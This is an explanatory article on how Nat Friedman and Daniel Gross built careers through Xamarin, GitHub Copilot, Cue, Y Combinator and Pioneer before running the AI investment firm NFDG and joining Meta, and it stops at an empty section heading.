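# How Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross came to found the investment firm NFDG

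## What NFDG was and the market it grew out of

NFDG was an American investment partnership that bought stakes in young technology companies, mostly in artificial intelligence (AI). Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross ran it, and its name joins their initials. Friedman had been chief executive of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Gross had directed machine-learning work at Apple and then been a partner at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for startups. Their holdings included the payments company Stripe, the chatbot maker Character AI and the AI search engine Perplexity, according to Investing.com's *Meta in talks to buy out AI venture fund* (2025).

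Friedman and Gross began working together in 2017, when they gave small grants to open-source AI projects. By 2023 they were managing a fund of more than $1 billion. Accounts differ on when, between those dates, the two friends' startup investing became a firm. The firm's end is easier to date because both men went to work for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in mid-2025.

### Angels, funds and accelerators

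The firm's founding is hard to date, partly because Friedman and Gross invested in several ways, some of which are better documented than others.

An angel investor puts their own money into a young company, usually a small amount at an early stage, when the company may have only two people and a demo. Angels don't answer to anyone or need an organisation, so a person can become one in an afternoon. Two people who often invest together may not be able to say later when they became partners.

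A venture fund is more formal. Most of the money comes from outsiders, such as university endowments, pension funds and rich families, who commit it for about ten years. The managers pick the startups and usually charge a fee of about 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of the profits. If a $1 billion fund paid out $3 billion on those terms, the managers would keep $400 million of the $2 billion profit. A fund has contracts and a closing date, so it is much easier to say when it began.

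Accelerators take in groups of startups for a few months and give each one the same amount of money, along with advice and introductions, usually in exchange for a small stake. Most accelerators copy the model of Y Combinator, which was founded in 2005. An accelerator's money can come from an angel investor or a venture fund, so the categories overlap.

A company with no customers is hard to price, so early investors often put off setting a price. Many use a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays cash now and receives shares later, when the startup next sells shares at an agreed price. Many SAFEs include a cap, a maximum valuation at which the money converts into shares, which protects the investor if the price rises sharply in the meantime. An uncapped SAFE sets no maximum.

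Friedman and Gross's AI Grant accelerator offered startups $250,000 through an uncapped SAFE. If a startup has 10 million shares and its next investors value it at $25 million, each share costs $2.50 and the SAFE converts into 100,000 shares, or about 1% of the company. If the new investors put in $5 million, they receive 2 million shares, which reduces the SAFE holder's stake to about 0.8%. With a $10 million cap, the same $250,000 would have converted at $1 a share and bought about 2.4% before the new money came in. If the next investors had instead valued the startup at $50 million, the uncapped SAFE would have bought only about 0.5% before their investment.

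An investor who holds an uncapped SAFE takes the risk of investing early but pays the price set in a later round. Founders like the arrangement for that reason. An investor who offers it has presumably decided that investing in the best companies matters more than getting a low price.

### The AI market from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next. Earlier models did this too, but people were surprised by how much else a model of GPT-3's size could do. Someone could type a few examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern, though nobody had trained it specifically to translate.

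GPT-3 let startups build machine-learning products without training their own models. A company that wanted software to sort customer complaints used to collect thousands of labelled complaints, hire machine-learning engineers and train its own model. With GPT-3, it could write a paragraph of instructions and pay OpenAI for the amount of text processed.

Image generators came next. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made images from written descriptions, and gradually let people in from a waiting list. Midjourney, a rival, opened to the public in July. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone with a decent graphics card could download and run at home.

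On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web page where visitors could talk to a descendant of GPT-3. About a million people signed up within five days. ChatGPT was new mostly as a product, since its underlying model was not much better than what developers could already pay to use.

In the rush that followed, demand for Nvidia's best GPUs exceeded supply through 2023. Training and running these models takes GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Cloud companies favoured customers who would sign long contracts for large numbers of chips, and even a well-funded startup could wait months. Friedman and Gross therefore set up their own GPU cluster, Andromeda, for companies they backed.

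NFDG's reputation rests largely on what its founders did near the end of the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, recalled when he introduced them at his company's conference in spring 2026 that they had seen breakthroughs in AI while "nobody was really focused on AI products". He said they put out a public call for such products in the summer of 2022, a couple of months before ChatGPT (Stripe, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*).

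Collison may be partial to NFDG, since it held a stake in Stripe, and "nobody" is too strong. GitHub already had Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and which Collison himself called perhaps the first successful mass-market AI product. Jasper, a startup that used GPT-3 to write marketing copy, raised $125 million in October 2022. Still, he seems broadly right that few startups were building on these models, and there were decent reasons for that.

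One problem for founders was access to GPT-3. Until November 2021, developers who wanted to use it had to join OpenAI's waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed applications before they could go live. A founder could spend months on a product and then find that OpenAI, the only supplier, would not allow it. OpenAI could also raise its prices or launch the same product itself.

The early model was also awkward to work with. GPT-3 continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. A user who typed a question might get an answer or five more questions in the same style. Developers learned to get better results with carefully built prompts, but a prompt that worked nine times in ten, though enough for a good demonstration, was too unreliable for a good product. OpenAI did not make versions trained to follow instructions the default until January 2022, less than a year before it released ChatGPT.

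There was also no proof that anyone wanted products built on these models. Many of the people who understood the models best worked in laboratories that rewarded them for new research results, and many investors had seen earlier waves of AI startups turn out to be consultancies with a research team attached. Demand looked obvious after ChatGPT, but it is hard to say how obvious it should have looked around early 2021, and an investor who passed then was not being foolish.

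### The fund, Safe Superintelligence and Meta

The best figures for the fund's size come from the technology news site The Information, in the week in June 2025 when Meta's interest became public. Miles Kruppa and Natasha Mascarenhas wrote that the fund had raised more than $1 billion two years earlier. A single unnamed person familiar with the Meta talks told Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg that the fund was by then worth "billions of dollars on paper".

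If "billions" means at least two billion, and all of those holdings came from the 2023 pool, the fund had at least roughly doubled in two years, though neither assumption is certain. The gains were also on paper. Fund managers generally value a stake at the share price from the startup's latest funding round, so in a boom a few high-priced rounds can raise the value of a whole fund before anyone has received any cash.

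By then both partners had been busy with other commitments for about a year. On 19 June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that his co-founders were Gross and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company's name refers to AI far more capable than people, built to do no harm. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product", with no product cycles to distract the staff and a business model meant to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Gross was its chief executive.

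NFDG also invested in Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 from NFDG and four other investors, including the large venture firms Sequoia and a16z, according to the company's *Updates* (2025). Gross was therefore both a partner in the firm that was buying and the head of the company that was selling. Venture capitalists sometimes help to start the companies they fund, but his dual role does show how far his work had moved from picking other people's startups. Friedman, meanwhile, had been on an advisory group at Meta for about a year when he joined the company, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*.

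Huang and Weinberg broke the news on 18 June 2025 that Meta was in advanced talks to hire Friedman and Gross and buy out part of their fund. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was then paying extraordinary sums to hire AI specialists. A week earlier Meta had completed a $14.3 billion deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Investing.com put the price of the stake in the fund at over $1 billion, though it was summarising The Information's story and had no source of its own. That figure is consistent with the whole fund being worth "billions".

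In a purchase of this kind, the buyer pays some of the fund's outside investors for their shares and takes over their claim on whatever the startups eventually return. Pairing the purchase with a job offer would make sense because those investors had committed their money to two particular people for about a decade, and both were about to leave after two years. The cash would ease their disappointment and arrive unusually early. Meta would gain an indirect interest in startups such as Perplexity and Character AI, which compete with its own AI assistant. The deal was still under negotiation in June 2025, and the reports show only that an offer was being prepared, not that a sale was completed.

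The hiring went through. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that Friedman would help Wang lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and would head its products and applied research. Gross left Safe Superintelligence on 29 June. A few days later, Sutskever told employees and investors that Gross's time there "has been winding down", and took over as chief executive. He also mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy Safe Superintelligence, and made clear that he meant to carry on.

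At the Stripe conference in spring 2026, when Patrick Collison asked about AI tools for businesses, Gross began his answer with "We used to run a venture firm". Stripe's programme still billed Friedman and Gross each as "Investor and Entrepreneur". Both descriptions can be fair, because a fund still owns its shares after its managers stop making new investments. Gross was talking about running the firm, so his remark leaves open what happened to its stakes.

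### Where the founders are now

At Meta, Gross works on computing power, not mostly on AI products as Huang and Weinberg had expected. In January 2026 Zuckerberg created Meta Compute, an initiative to build "tens of gigawatts" of AI infrastructure this decade (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). He put Gross in charge of it together with Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). Both report directly to Zuckerberg, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*. Gross plans how much capacity Meta will need in the long run, which suppliers it will commit to and what the business case is, according to Converge Digest. On 23 November 2026 Meta's *Media Gallery* still listed him among its executives as "Co-Lead, Meta Compute".

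Friedman is missing from that page, but he was evidently still helping to run Meta's AI products at the end of 2026, though his exact title is less certain than Gross's. In August 2025 Meta split the Superintelligence Labs into four teams, and he took the one that turns the company's models and research into consumer products, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. In January 2026 *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart by Mann and Huang for The Information, listed him as the division's co-leader with Wang. In November 2026 Meta bought Conductor, a startup whose app lets programmers run several AI coding agents at once. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reported that Conductor's chief executive, Charlie Holtz, said his team would work with Friedman and Wang at the lab.

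## Nat Friedman's path through Xamarin, Microsoft and GitHub

Friedman spent about two decades making tools for programmers before he became a full-time investor. He co-founded two companies, sold both, and then ran GitHub for three years, during which it built Copilot. He gave the fullest account of the GitHub years in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Thomas Dohmke, who worked for Friedman at Microsoft and later succeeded him at GitHub, gave his version in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, recorded around June 2024. Both men have reason to present those years as a success, though their accounts differ in places.

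### Ximian and Xamarin

Friedman started his first company in 1999, the year he graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the programmer Miguel de Icaza. De Icaza had already begun GNOME, a free set of windows, menus and desktop programs for the Linux operating system. Their company, which they eventually named Ximian, developed software for GNOME and sold related products and support. Patrick Collison slightly overstated Friedman's role when he introduced him at the Stripe conference in 2026 as one of GNOME's cofounders.

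Novell, an American software company, bought Ximian in August 2003, and Friedman stayed at Novell until January 2010. De Icaza meanwhile worked on Mono, a free version of .NET, Microsoft's system for writing and running programs. In spring 2011 Novell's new owner laid off Mono's American developers. Within weeks, De Icaza and Friedman founded Xamarin to continue the work, with Friedman as chief executive.

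Xamarin sold a way to avoid writing the same phone app twice. At the time, programmers wrote iPhone apps in Objective-C and Android apps in Java. A bank that wanted both needed two versions of everything, including the parts customers don't see, such as the code that checks a password or adds up a balance. If the bank changed its overdraft rules, two teams had to make the same change.

With Xamarin, the bank's programmers could write the hidden parts once, in Microsoft's language C#, and use them on both phones. They still built the screens separately, also in C#, using Apple's own buttons and menus on the iPhone and Google's on Android, so the app looked ordinary to customers on either phone. In 2014 Xamarin added a tool that let programmers describe a screen once for several systems. Xamarin saved the most work on apps with complicated rules and plain screens, which could share nearly all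 their code, and much less on apps that consisted mostly of elaborate screens.

Microsoft agreed to buy Xamarin in February 2016, and press reports put the price at $400 million to $500 million. Xamarin's tools let programmers who knew Microsoft's C# language write apps for its rivals' phones, which is presumably why Microsoft wanted them. Within weeks, Microsoft was giving the tools away with Visual Studio, its program for writing software.

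### How Microsoft came to buy GitHub

Friedman told Patel that he hadn't expected to stay at Microsoft for more than a year or so. In his first week, in March or April 2016, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked him what the company should do, and Friedman said it should buy GitHub. Nadella replied that Microsoft had thought about it but might not be able to get away with it. Friedman's contribution was to bring the idea back at a better time.

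He argued in a memo that programmers were increasingly choosing the software their employers paid for, a choice IT departments used to make. Microsoft knew how to sell to IT departments, but a new generation of programmers felt no attachment to the company, and GitHub had more of them than anyone else. If Microsoft bought the site and did "a merely competent job of running it", those programmers might start to consider its other products. On this argument, GitHub didn't have to earn back its price from subscriptions alone, because part of the return could come from sales of Microsoft's other products.

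Friedman recalls that Nadella answered within six or seven minutes and called a meeting with several senior executives. Friedman talked for about 20 minutes. Nadella agreed to the purchase, said GitHub should run independently, as Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn did, and told Friedman he would be its chief executive. He also asked whether Microsoft could buy GitHub for $2 billion, roughly what investors had thought it was worth in 2015, but Microsoft ended up paying $7.5 billion. Rumors of interest from Google had helped prompt the memo, and Friedman suspected that GitHub's own team had made up the rumors.

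Friedman's dates are slightly inconsistent. He said he wrote the memo about a year after the spring 2016 conversation, and that the deal was announced three weeks after the meeting. Microsoft announced the deal on 4 June 2018, so he probably wrote the memo that spring, two years after he first raised the subject. The error is harmless, but he was telling the story from memory about five years later, and his figure of six or seven minutes may be no more exact.

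Dohmke, who was a product manager on Friedman's team in 2018 and then managed GitHub's integration into Microsoft, told Sequoia Capital that buying GitHub was Friedman's idea. He said the original case for the purchase had "a little paragraph in it about AI", which he called more of a moonshot, so Copilot was evidently not the reason Microsoft bought GitHub.

### A fix every day for 100 days

News that Microsoft was buying GitHub leaked on a Friday, and programmers spent the weekend urging one another to leave the site. They were suspicious because Microsoft had long treated open-source software as a threat, and GitHub hosted much of it. Friedman said that when he was young, he thought Microsoft might manage to stop open-source software, perhaps with patents.

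Friedman thinks Monday's official announcement calmed only a few people, who knew that he came from open source and decided to wait a few months before moving their code. The purchase closed in October 2018. On his first morning as chief executive, he showed GitHub's heads of engineering and product a list of complaints. GitHub had no official public channel for feedback, so users had made their own and been voting on one another's requests for years. He sorted the list by votes and asked the managers to pick one item and release a fix by the end of the day. They objected that some fixes meant reorganising databases, which would take longer than a day. Then they found a feature that someone had half finished. He told them they would do this every day for the next 100 days.

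The fixes were small because he wanted users to see at once that their interests came first. He said that if GitHub's first change had been to add Skype, which Microsoft owned, developers would have concluded that the company had new priorities. He also learned about GitHub faster through this routine than he could have from one six-month project. He found out which teams were good and which parts of the code were in poor shape, and when a bad design was released, he could ask how that had happened.

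Friedman believes the fixes earned some trust, but he conceded that nobody knows whether they made a big difference. That seems right, since Microsoft's promise of independence and his own background could have had the same effect. GitHub also bought several companies while he ran it, including Semmle, which made software for finding security flaws. Semmle's founder, Oege de Moor, later worked on Copilot.

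### Designing Copilot

After seeing GPT-3 in 2020, Friedman decided that GitHub had to build something with it, though he didn't know what. He was already interested in AI and had started AI Grant in 2017 while at Microsoft. He contacted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, who had been trying the model on code and agreed to collaborate. Microsoft's investment of about $1 billion in OpenAI the year before probably helped.

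Dohmke remembers a video call in June 2020 on which GitHub staff watched de Moor type requests into GPT-3 and saw that it could write code with correct syntax. For a more careful test, GitHub's senior engineers contributed coding exercises like those used in job interviews, and the team took functions, blocks of code that each do one job, from open-source Python projects. They worked with OpenAI to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the task. By August it could solve 92% of the exercises but only 52% of the functions from real projects. Dohmke attributed the gap to the exercises specifying what the code should do more fully than real projects do.

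Even so, it took several attempts to turn the model into a product people would use. Friedman's first idea was a chatbot that answered programming questions, and de Moor and another engineer, Alex Graveley, started on a prototype. It did very well in demonstrations, but Friedman told Patel that in ordinary use about 25% of its answers were incredible and the other 75% were useless and wrong. Users would have to read four answers, on average, to get a good one, and check each one. The 25% was a spoken estimate, and it doesn't contradict Dohmke's 92%, because people ask vaguer questions than examiners do and the chatbot may have used an earlier model. Friedman concluded that every AI product has a fantastic demo and that this isn't enough, which was useful to know because he would soon be judging startups by their demos.

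The team then moved the model into the editor, the program in which people write code, and had it write whole functions. Friedman said this wasn't satisfying but didn't say why. A likely reason is that a long passage can contain more errors, and the programmer must check all of it. Next they tried short completions in a drop-down list, which editors already used to finish the names of commands. Programmers liked this better, but the list was an awkward place to show code, and short completions left out the longer passages that made the model impressive.

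They kept a separate command for those longer passages. The programmer pressed a key, waited, and then chose among several versions of a function. Several people had thought of this independently, partly because the choices could be used to improve the model. But it turned out to be tiring, because reading an unfamiliar block of code takes effort and the programmer had to read three. Often none was any good, or it was hard to tell which was best.

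Graveley, who had worked at Ximian years earlier, suggested a way to combine short and long completions. Software can represent a program as a tree, in which a function contains its steps and a loop contains the steps it repeats. The cursor's place in that tree helps predict how much code the programmer wants next. If someone has just typed the first line of a function for averaging a list of numbers, the cursor is at the start of an empty block, so Copilot suggests the whole calculation. If the cursor is halfway through a line inside the function, Copilot suggests only the rest of that line.

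The suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor, as Gmail's sentence suggestions already did, and the programmer could accept it or keep typing. A bad suggestion now took only a glance to reject, whereas with the menu programmers had spent several minutes requesting and reading one, so a model that was often wrong could still be useful. Suggestions had to appear before the programmer typed past them, so the team needed a model small enough to respond quickly and large enough to be accurate. Friedman said that all this took four or five months of tinkering.

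He knew that Copilot had worked when he saw that more than 60% of the GitHub engineers who installed it still had it on after 30 days. That is high for an early version of a tool that interrupts people all day and can be switched off in seconds. But these users were a few hundred GitHub employees, who may have been more patient than outsiders. Dohmke also recalled a very favourable internal survey in early 2021. After the public preview began, his team reported that Copilot was writing 25% of the Python code in files where programmers had it switched on. He found this so hard to believe that he sent them back to check.

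### Launch and credit

GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot, with limited places, on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2022) released it to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month or $100 a year, and free to students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects. By then more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022). In his introduction at the Stripe conference, Collison dated the launch to 2020, which is when the work began. His brother John added that Copilot came out "quite a few years" before ChatGPT, but the preview came out 17 months before ChatGPT and the paid product five months before.

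Collison also called Friedman "the creator, the architect behind GitHub Copilot". Friedman himself shared the credit on launch day, saying GitHub had spent the past year building Copilot with the "incredibly talented team at OpenAI" (quoted in Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). Copilot depended on OpenAI's Codex, the model that wrote the code. According to Dohmke, De Moor ran the early experiments. Friedman says Graveley worked out how to decide the length of a suggestion. Dohmke says a developer called Alex, presumably Graveley, also came up with the name, which appealed to Friedman because he flies planes as a hobby.

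Friedman did what a good executive does. After seeing GPT-3, he went straight to OpenAI, put strong engineers on the problem, and kept them on it through several failed designs. He also seems to have followed the designs closely, since he could explain two years later why each had failed. Several people at two companies designed the system, so they share the title of "architect" in that sense. Friedman has a strong claim to it if it means the person who decided there would be a product and kept at it until people wanted to use it, though the details come mostly from his own account.

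### The dispute over the training code

Copilot could write code because OpenAI had trained Codex on an enormous amount of it. Many of the people who wrote that code objected that nobody had asked them. Open-source code is free to reuse, but usually on conditions, and one of the most common is that any copy must include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. If Copilot reproduces a passage without them, a programmer who accepts the suggestion may break a licence without knowing it existed.

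When Sequoia Capital asked about GitHub's data, Dohmke replied that OpenAI had used publicly available code and had no special access to it. Other startups could get the same code from GitHub or from public archives. This addresses the suspicion that GitHub gave OpenAI code that others couldn't get, but it does little to answer an author who objects to any training on public code, because a licence's conditions apply however someone obtained the copy. The trade group CCIA, which filed a brief supporting GitHub, gave a fuller defence, arguing that such training is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

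Two anonymous developers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, and others joined them later, according to Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan (2024) in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*. Their main remaining claim rested on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids people to remove identifying details, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a copyrighted work. The district judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed that claim in June 2024. He noted that the developers hadn't given any example of Copilot producing an identical copy of a work, Law360 reported in *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

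A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI had argued that the developers' injuries were only hypothetical, according to Law360's *Doe, et al. v. Github, Inc., et al*. The court disagreed and found the risk of harm substantial enough for the developers to sue. But Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that Copilot doesn't remove an author's name from an existing copy, which is all the law in question covers. It creates new works that never had the name in them.

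In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as a win for programmers. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations had sided with the developers. CCIA went further in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026), which said the court "saves AI Training". That overstates the result. No ordinary claim of copyright infringement was left in the case, so the judges did not need to decide whether training is fair use. They also declined to consider an argument about the "input" side of Copilot because the developers had forfeited it. CCIA acknowledged that AI-written code can still break copyright law, and that a close resemblance can still count as evidence that someone removed an author's details.

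The developers also have two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. As of the September 2026 ruling, they had lost their main argument but could still pursue those claims, and the court had not answered their original complaint about consent.

### Friedman's departure

Friedman announced on 3 November 2021 that he was leaving GitHub. Copilot had been in preview for four months, and GitHub had not yet charged anyone for it. Dohmke replaced him later that month. In a farewell post on GitHub's blog, Friedman said that after more than five years at Microsoft he wanted to go back to his startup roots, and that he planned to advise and invest in founders and developers, which he went on to do.

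## Daniel Gross's path through Cue, Apple, Y Combinator and Pioneer

In early 2010, around the time Friedman left Novell, Gross moved from Israel to California at age 18 to join Y Combinator. He later wrote that his father had sent him an article about the programme, and that he applied from an Israeli military camp with his laptop connected to a Nokia phone. He came to see that casual application as the luckiest event of his career, and in 2018 he started Pioneer to give other people the same kind of luck.

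Gross and a school friend pitched an eBay-like marketplace where shoppers could watch one another bid. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham disliked the idea but offered them a place if they would build something else, Gross said in The Next Web's *Greplin Founder Daniel Gross on his amazing story behind building the company* (2011). The friend soon left. Gross then built a browser extension that collected the commission retailers pay for sending them a buyer and gave it to a charity of the user's choice. Forty-eight hours before Demo Day, when Y Combinator's startups present to investors, Amazon changed its terms to forbid this.

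Graham told Gross to go through his list of ideas and pick the one he would use himself that day. Gross picked a search engine for a person's own accounts, which became Greplin, and built a rough prototype in two days. He called the investors' response lukewarm at best. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, was the first to join his first angel round, and he had $300 in the bank on the day the round closed. After he had raised about $500,000, a Y Combinator partner introduced him to Robby Walker, an engineer who had sold an earlier startup to Google. Walker left Google to become Gross's co-founder.

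### From Greplin to Cue

Greplin launched in September 2010 and opened to the general public on 16 February 2011, according to *Greplin Is Here To Search Your Personal Social Networks* (Oppong, 2011). It addressed the fairly new problem of personal information scattered across sites, each with its own search box, some of them bad. The address of a party, for example, might be in an email, a calendar entry or a Facebook event. Belshaw (2010) wrote in *Greplin* that he wanted it because he had 3,615 Twitter followers and couldn't remember whom he had already spoken to, or where.

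A new user chose which accounts to connect, such as Gmail, Google Docs, Twitter and LinkedIn. For most of them, the user gave Greplin permission to read the account without sharing a password. Greplin then copied the text and built an index, which Gross compared to the one at the back of a book. Such an index lists, for each word, every message or file that contains it. A search for "pizza Thursday" returns whatever is on both words' lists, so the software doesn't have to reread two years of email.

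Google can spread the cost of its web index over everyone who uses it, but Greplin had to index each person's data separately. Gross gave server costs as one reason for taking $4 million from the venture firm Sequoia in February 2011, so soon after the angel round. He also thought experienced engineers would be afraid to join a company with only a few hundred thousand dollars.

In June 2012 Greplin became Cue, an app that gave users an overview of their day without requiring a search. It drew on email, contacts and calendars, and could show an appointment with its location and the people involved. Cue raised another $10 million from Index Ventures that November. Gross says Sequoia invested in two rounds, so it presumably joined this one as well.

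Cue announced on 2 October 2013 that it was shutting down, and reports that Apple had bought it came out the next day. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Personal Assistant App Cue* (2013) put the price at $40 million to $60 million, roughly three to four times what Cue had raised. NDTV's *Apple acquires personal assistant app Cue* gave a range starting at $35 million. Apple disclosed no price and said only that it buys smaller companies from time to time.

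Apple removed Cue's app from its store, and Cue announced on its website that the service had ended, paying customers could get refunds and users' data had been permanently deleted, according to iClarified's *Apple Acquires Cue Personal Assistant App* (2013). Apple had evidently bought the team and its technology, not the customers. Gross has since written that he was 23 at the time of the sale, but he told The Next Web in early 2011 that he was 19, so he was at most 22 when Cue was sold.

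### What Gross did at Apple

Descriptions of Gross's job at Apple have become grander with time. When he left in January 2017, 9to5Mac's *Cue co-founder leaving Apple to become partner at venture capital firm* called him a director. That August, 20VC's *YC's Daniel Gross on How YC Can Democratise AI* (2017) added that he had focused on machine learning. Y Combinator's announcement, Seibel's *Welcome Daniel, Nicole, Stephanie, Steven and Tatyana!* (2017), already went further, crediting him with leading machine-learning efforts across Apple's phone and computer software for three years. In 2026 Patrick Collison told the Stripe conference that Gross "started the AI team at Apple".

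Apple bought the voice assistant Siri in 2010 and put it on the iPhone in 2011, two years before Gross arrived, so Collison's version can't be right if it means that Apple had no AI team before him. Gross is also unlikely to have been in charge of all Apple's AI, because directors there rank below vice-presidents. He may well have started one of its AI teams, as founders who bring their own engineers often do.

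Gross describes his work at Apple more modestly than Collison does. He said in Indie Hackers' *Daniel Gross of Pioneer* that he had run machine-learning projects across Apple's phones, computers and watch, and on his website, *Daniel Gross*, he writes of running "AI and search projects". This is probably about right, since he led several projects and their results reached several products, but it is harder to identify those results. 9to5Mac traced some AI features in Apple's software partly to the Cue purchase, but Apple rarely credits a feature to a particular person.

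### The Y Combinator years

Gross joined Y Combinator as a partner in January 2017. Two months later he announced a group for AI companies in Y Combinator's next batch of startups. In *YC AI*, Gross (2017) called the group an experiment and conceded that people who thought AI was overhyped "might be right".

The startups would get meetings with engineers experienced in machine learning, extra credits for renting GPUs, and talks by leaders in the field. This help made sense before GPT-3, when most such startups still had to train their own models. Gross hoped to offer access to private datasets later, because he didn't want companies like Google and Facebook to keep the technology to themselves.

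Gross would take AI companies from any industry, provided the team had enough machine-learning experience. He specifically asked for robot factories. People still assembled iPhones because robot arms were hard to set up and worked poorly when something broke. He thought robots that learned could soon compete with human workers. He also wanted startups that retrained workers, since he expected AI to change many jobs. He started AI Grant with Friedman alongside this work.

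Gross left Y Combinator in 2018, by 25 October at the latest, when Y Combinator published his talk *How to Win* (2018) and introduced him as a "former YC Partner". His launch post for Pioneer, dated 9 August, mentions that he had stepped down, but he may have added that line later. 20VC's *The Commonalities In The Makings Of Truly Great People* (2018) still called him Y Combinator's head of AI on 26 August, and Indie Hackers did so even later. Podcast hosts often work from old biographies, so Y Combinator's own description should count for more. August is the most likely month, because Relayto's *#66 Daniel Gross*, which reposts a Business Insider ranking of investors, says he left to launch Pioneer.

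### How Pioneer's contest worked

Gross launched Pioneer with money from Stripe and the investor Marc Andreessen. He told The New York Times that he wanted to build "a kind of search engine for finding great people", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Pioneer project* (2018). His launch post cited research by the economist Raj Chetty, who found that children from the richest 1% of American families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. It also cited an experiment in which a $6 mailing persuaded clever, poor students to apply to better colleges. Applying to Y Combinator had changed Gross's own life, and he thought software might be able to give everyone a similarly small push.

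Anyone could enter Pioneer's tournament with a startup, a charity, a piece of research or a novel. In the original version, contestants described a project and posted weekly updates for a month. They voted on one another's projects, as did experts, whose votes counted somewhat more. A public leaderboard showed the points. In *Pioneer's Holiday Tournament*, Gross called the tournament "Fortnite, for productivity".

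Many people who lost, and some who won, came back the next month, so Pioneer made the contest continuous. A winner described the later routine in HackerNoon's *This is how I win Pioneer*. On Sunday each player reported on the past week and set goals for the next. On Monday players chose between pairs of other people's reports ten times, reading about 20 in all. An expert decided whether to admit players who reached the top 50 in the world. Pioneer didn't count earlier winners toward the 50, according to its *FAQ*.

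Pioneer's contestants judged one another's reports. If each contestant reads 20 reports, each report gets about 20 readers, however many people enter. A university, by contrast, needs twice as many admissions officers when applications double. Gross had this difference in mind when he complained in Afrogalaxy's *This Startup Thinks It Can Solve Global Inequality With...a Video Game?* (2019) that venture capital "pretty much operates like a business from the 18th century".

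But contestants may not be good judges. They are competing with the people they rank, and few of them could assess a new material for treating sepsis, which was one of the first winning projects. Weekly scores also favour work that shows progress every week, which an app usually does but a mathematical proof may not. In the Indie Hackers interview, Gross said he would start with supervision and "dial it down to zero". The economist Tyler Cowen would review young economists, and Stephen Wolfram mathematicians, until Pioneer had enough data to make the contestants' votes match the experts'. Gross expected to be close to that within months.

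Experts were still choosing the winners of Pioneer's contest in 2020, and in April 2023 Pioneer closed the contest because "a lot of great founders didn't enjoy it" and found it complicated. Applicants now fill in a form and, if it is good enough, have an interview, which is much closer to the method Gross had set out to replace.

### What winners received, and how they did

Pioneer (2018) revised its offer eight days after the launch. In October it offered winners $5,000, with an option for $100,000 more, and promised winners of the second contest another $6,000 in lumens, a cryptocurrency. By December the basic award had fallen to a $1,000 grant.

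In January 2020 Pioneer narrowed the contest to projects that might become businesses. It dropped the grant and began taking 1% of each winner's company in return for a month of coaching, a flight to Silicon Valley, $100,000 in cloud-computing credits and some cryptocurrency. Pioneer may have been right, though it also had an interest in saying so, when it argued that its brand and network had helped winners more than the cash.

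Pioneer could offer winners more money at fixed prices. The cheapest deal was $20,000 for 5% of the company, which values it at $400,000. In December 2021 Pioneer (2021) offered the same $20,000 for an extra 1%, which implies a valuation of $2 million, five times what founders were getting two years earlier.

The first contest drew applicants aged 12 to 87 from 100 countries, and Pioneer named 17 winners. They included a 23-year-old in Ghana who sold Bitcoin by text message and a 28-year-old starting a bicycle delivery service in Kampala. But ten of the 17 were listed as living at least partly in the United States. One was studying at Harvard and another worked at Apple, so not all of them were outsiders in the sense Gross had described.

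Pioneer had funded 100 people from more than 30 countries by February 2020 (Pioneer, 2020). About 30% of the winners who started companies had by then raised money from other investors. By the end of 2021, Pioneer had backed more than 130 companies, which had raised over $100 million. Two of them, Roboflow and Iron Fish, raised a combined $47.7 million of that in one round each, so the total is a poor guide to how much a typical winner raised.

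Roboflow, which makes tools for training software to recognise images, is also the best evidence that the leaderboard measured something useful. It spent 77 weeks in first place, more than any other company. But it is only one company, and Pioneer's backing may have helped it raise money. Nobody settled the question by comparing winners with similar people who had narrowly missed out.

### Gross's views on talent

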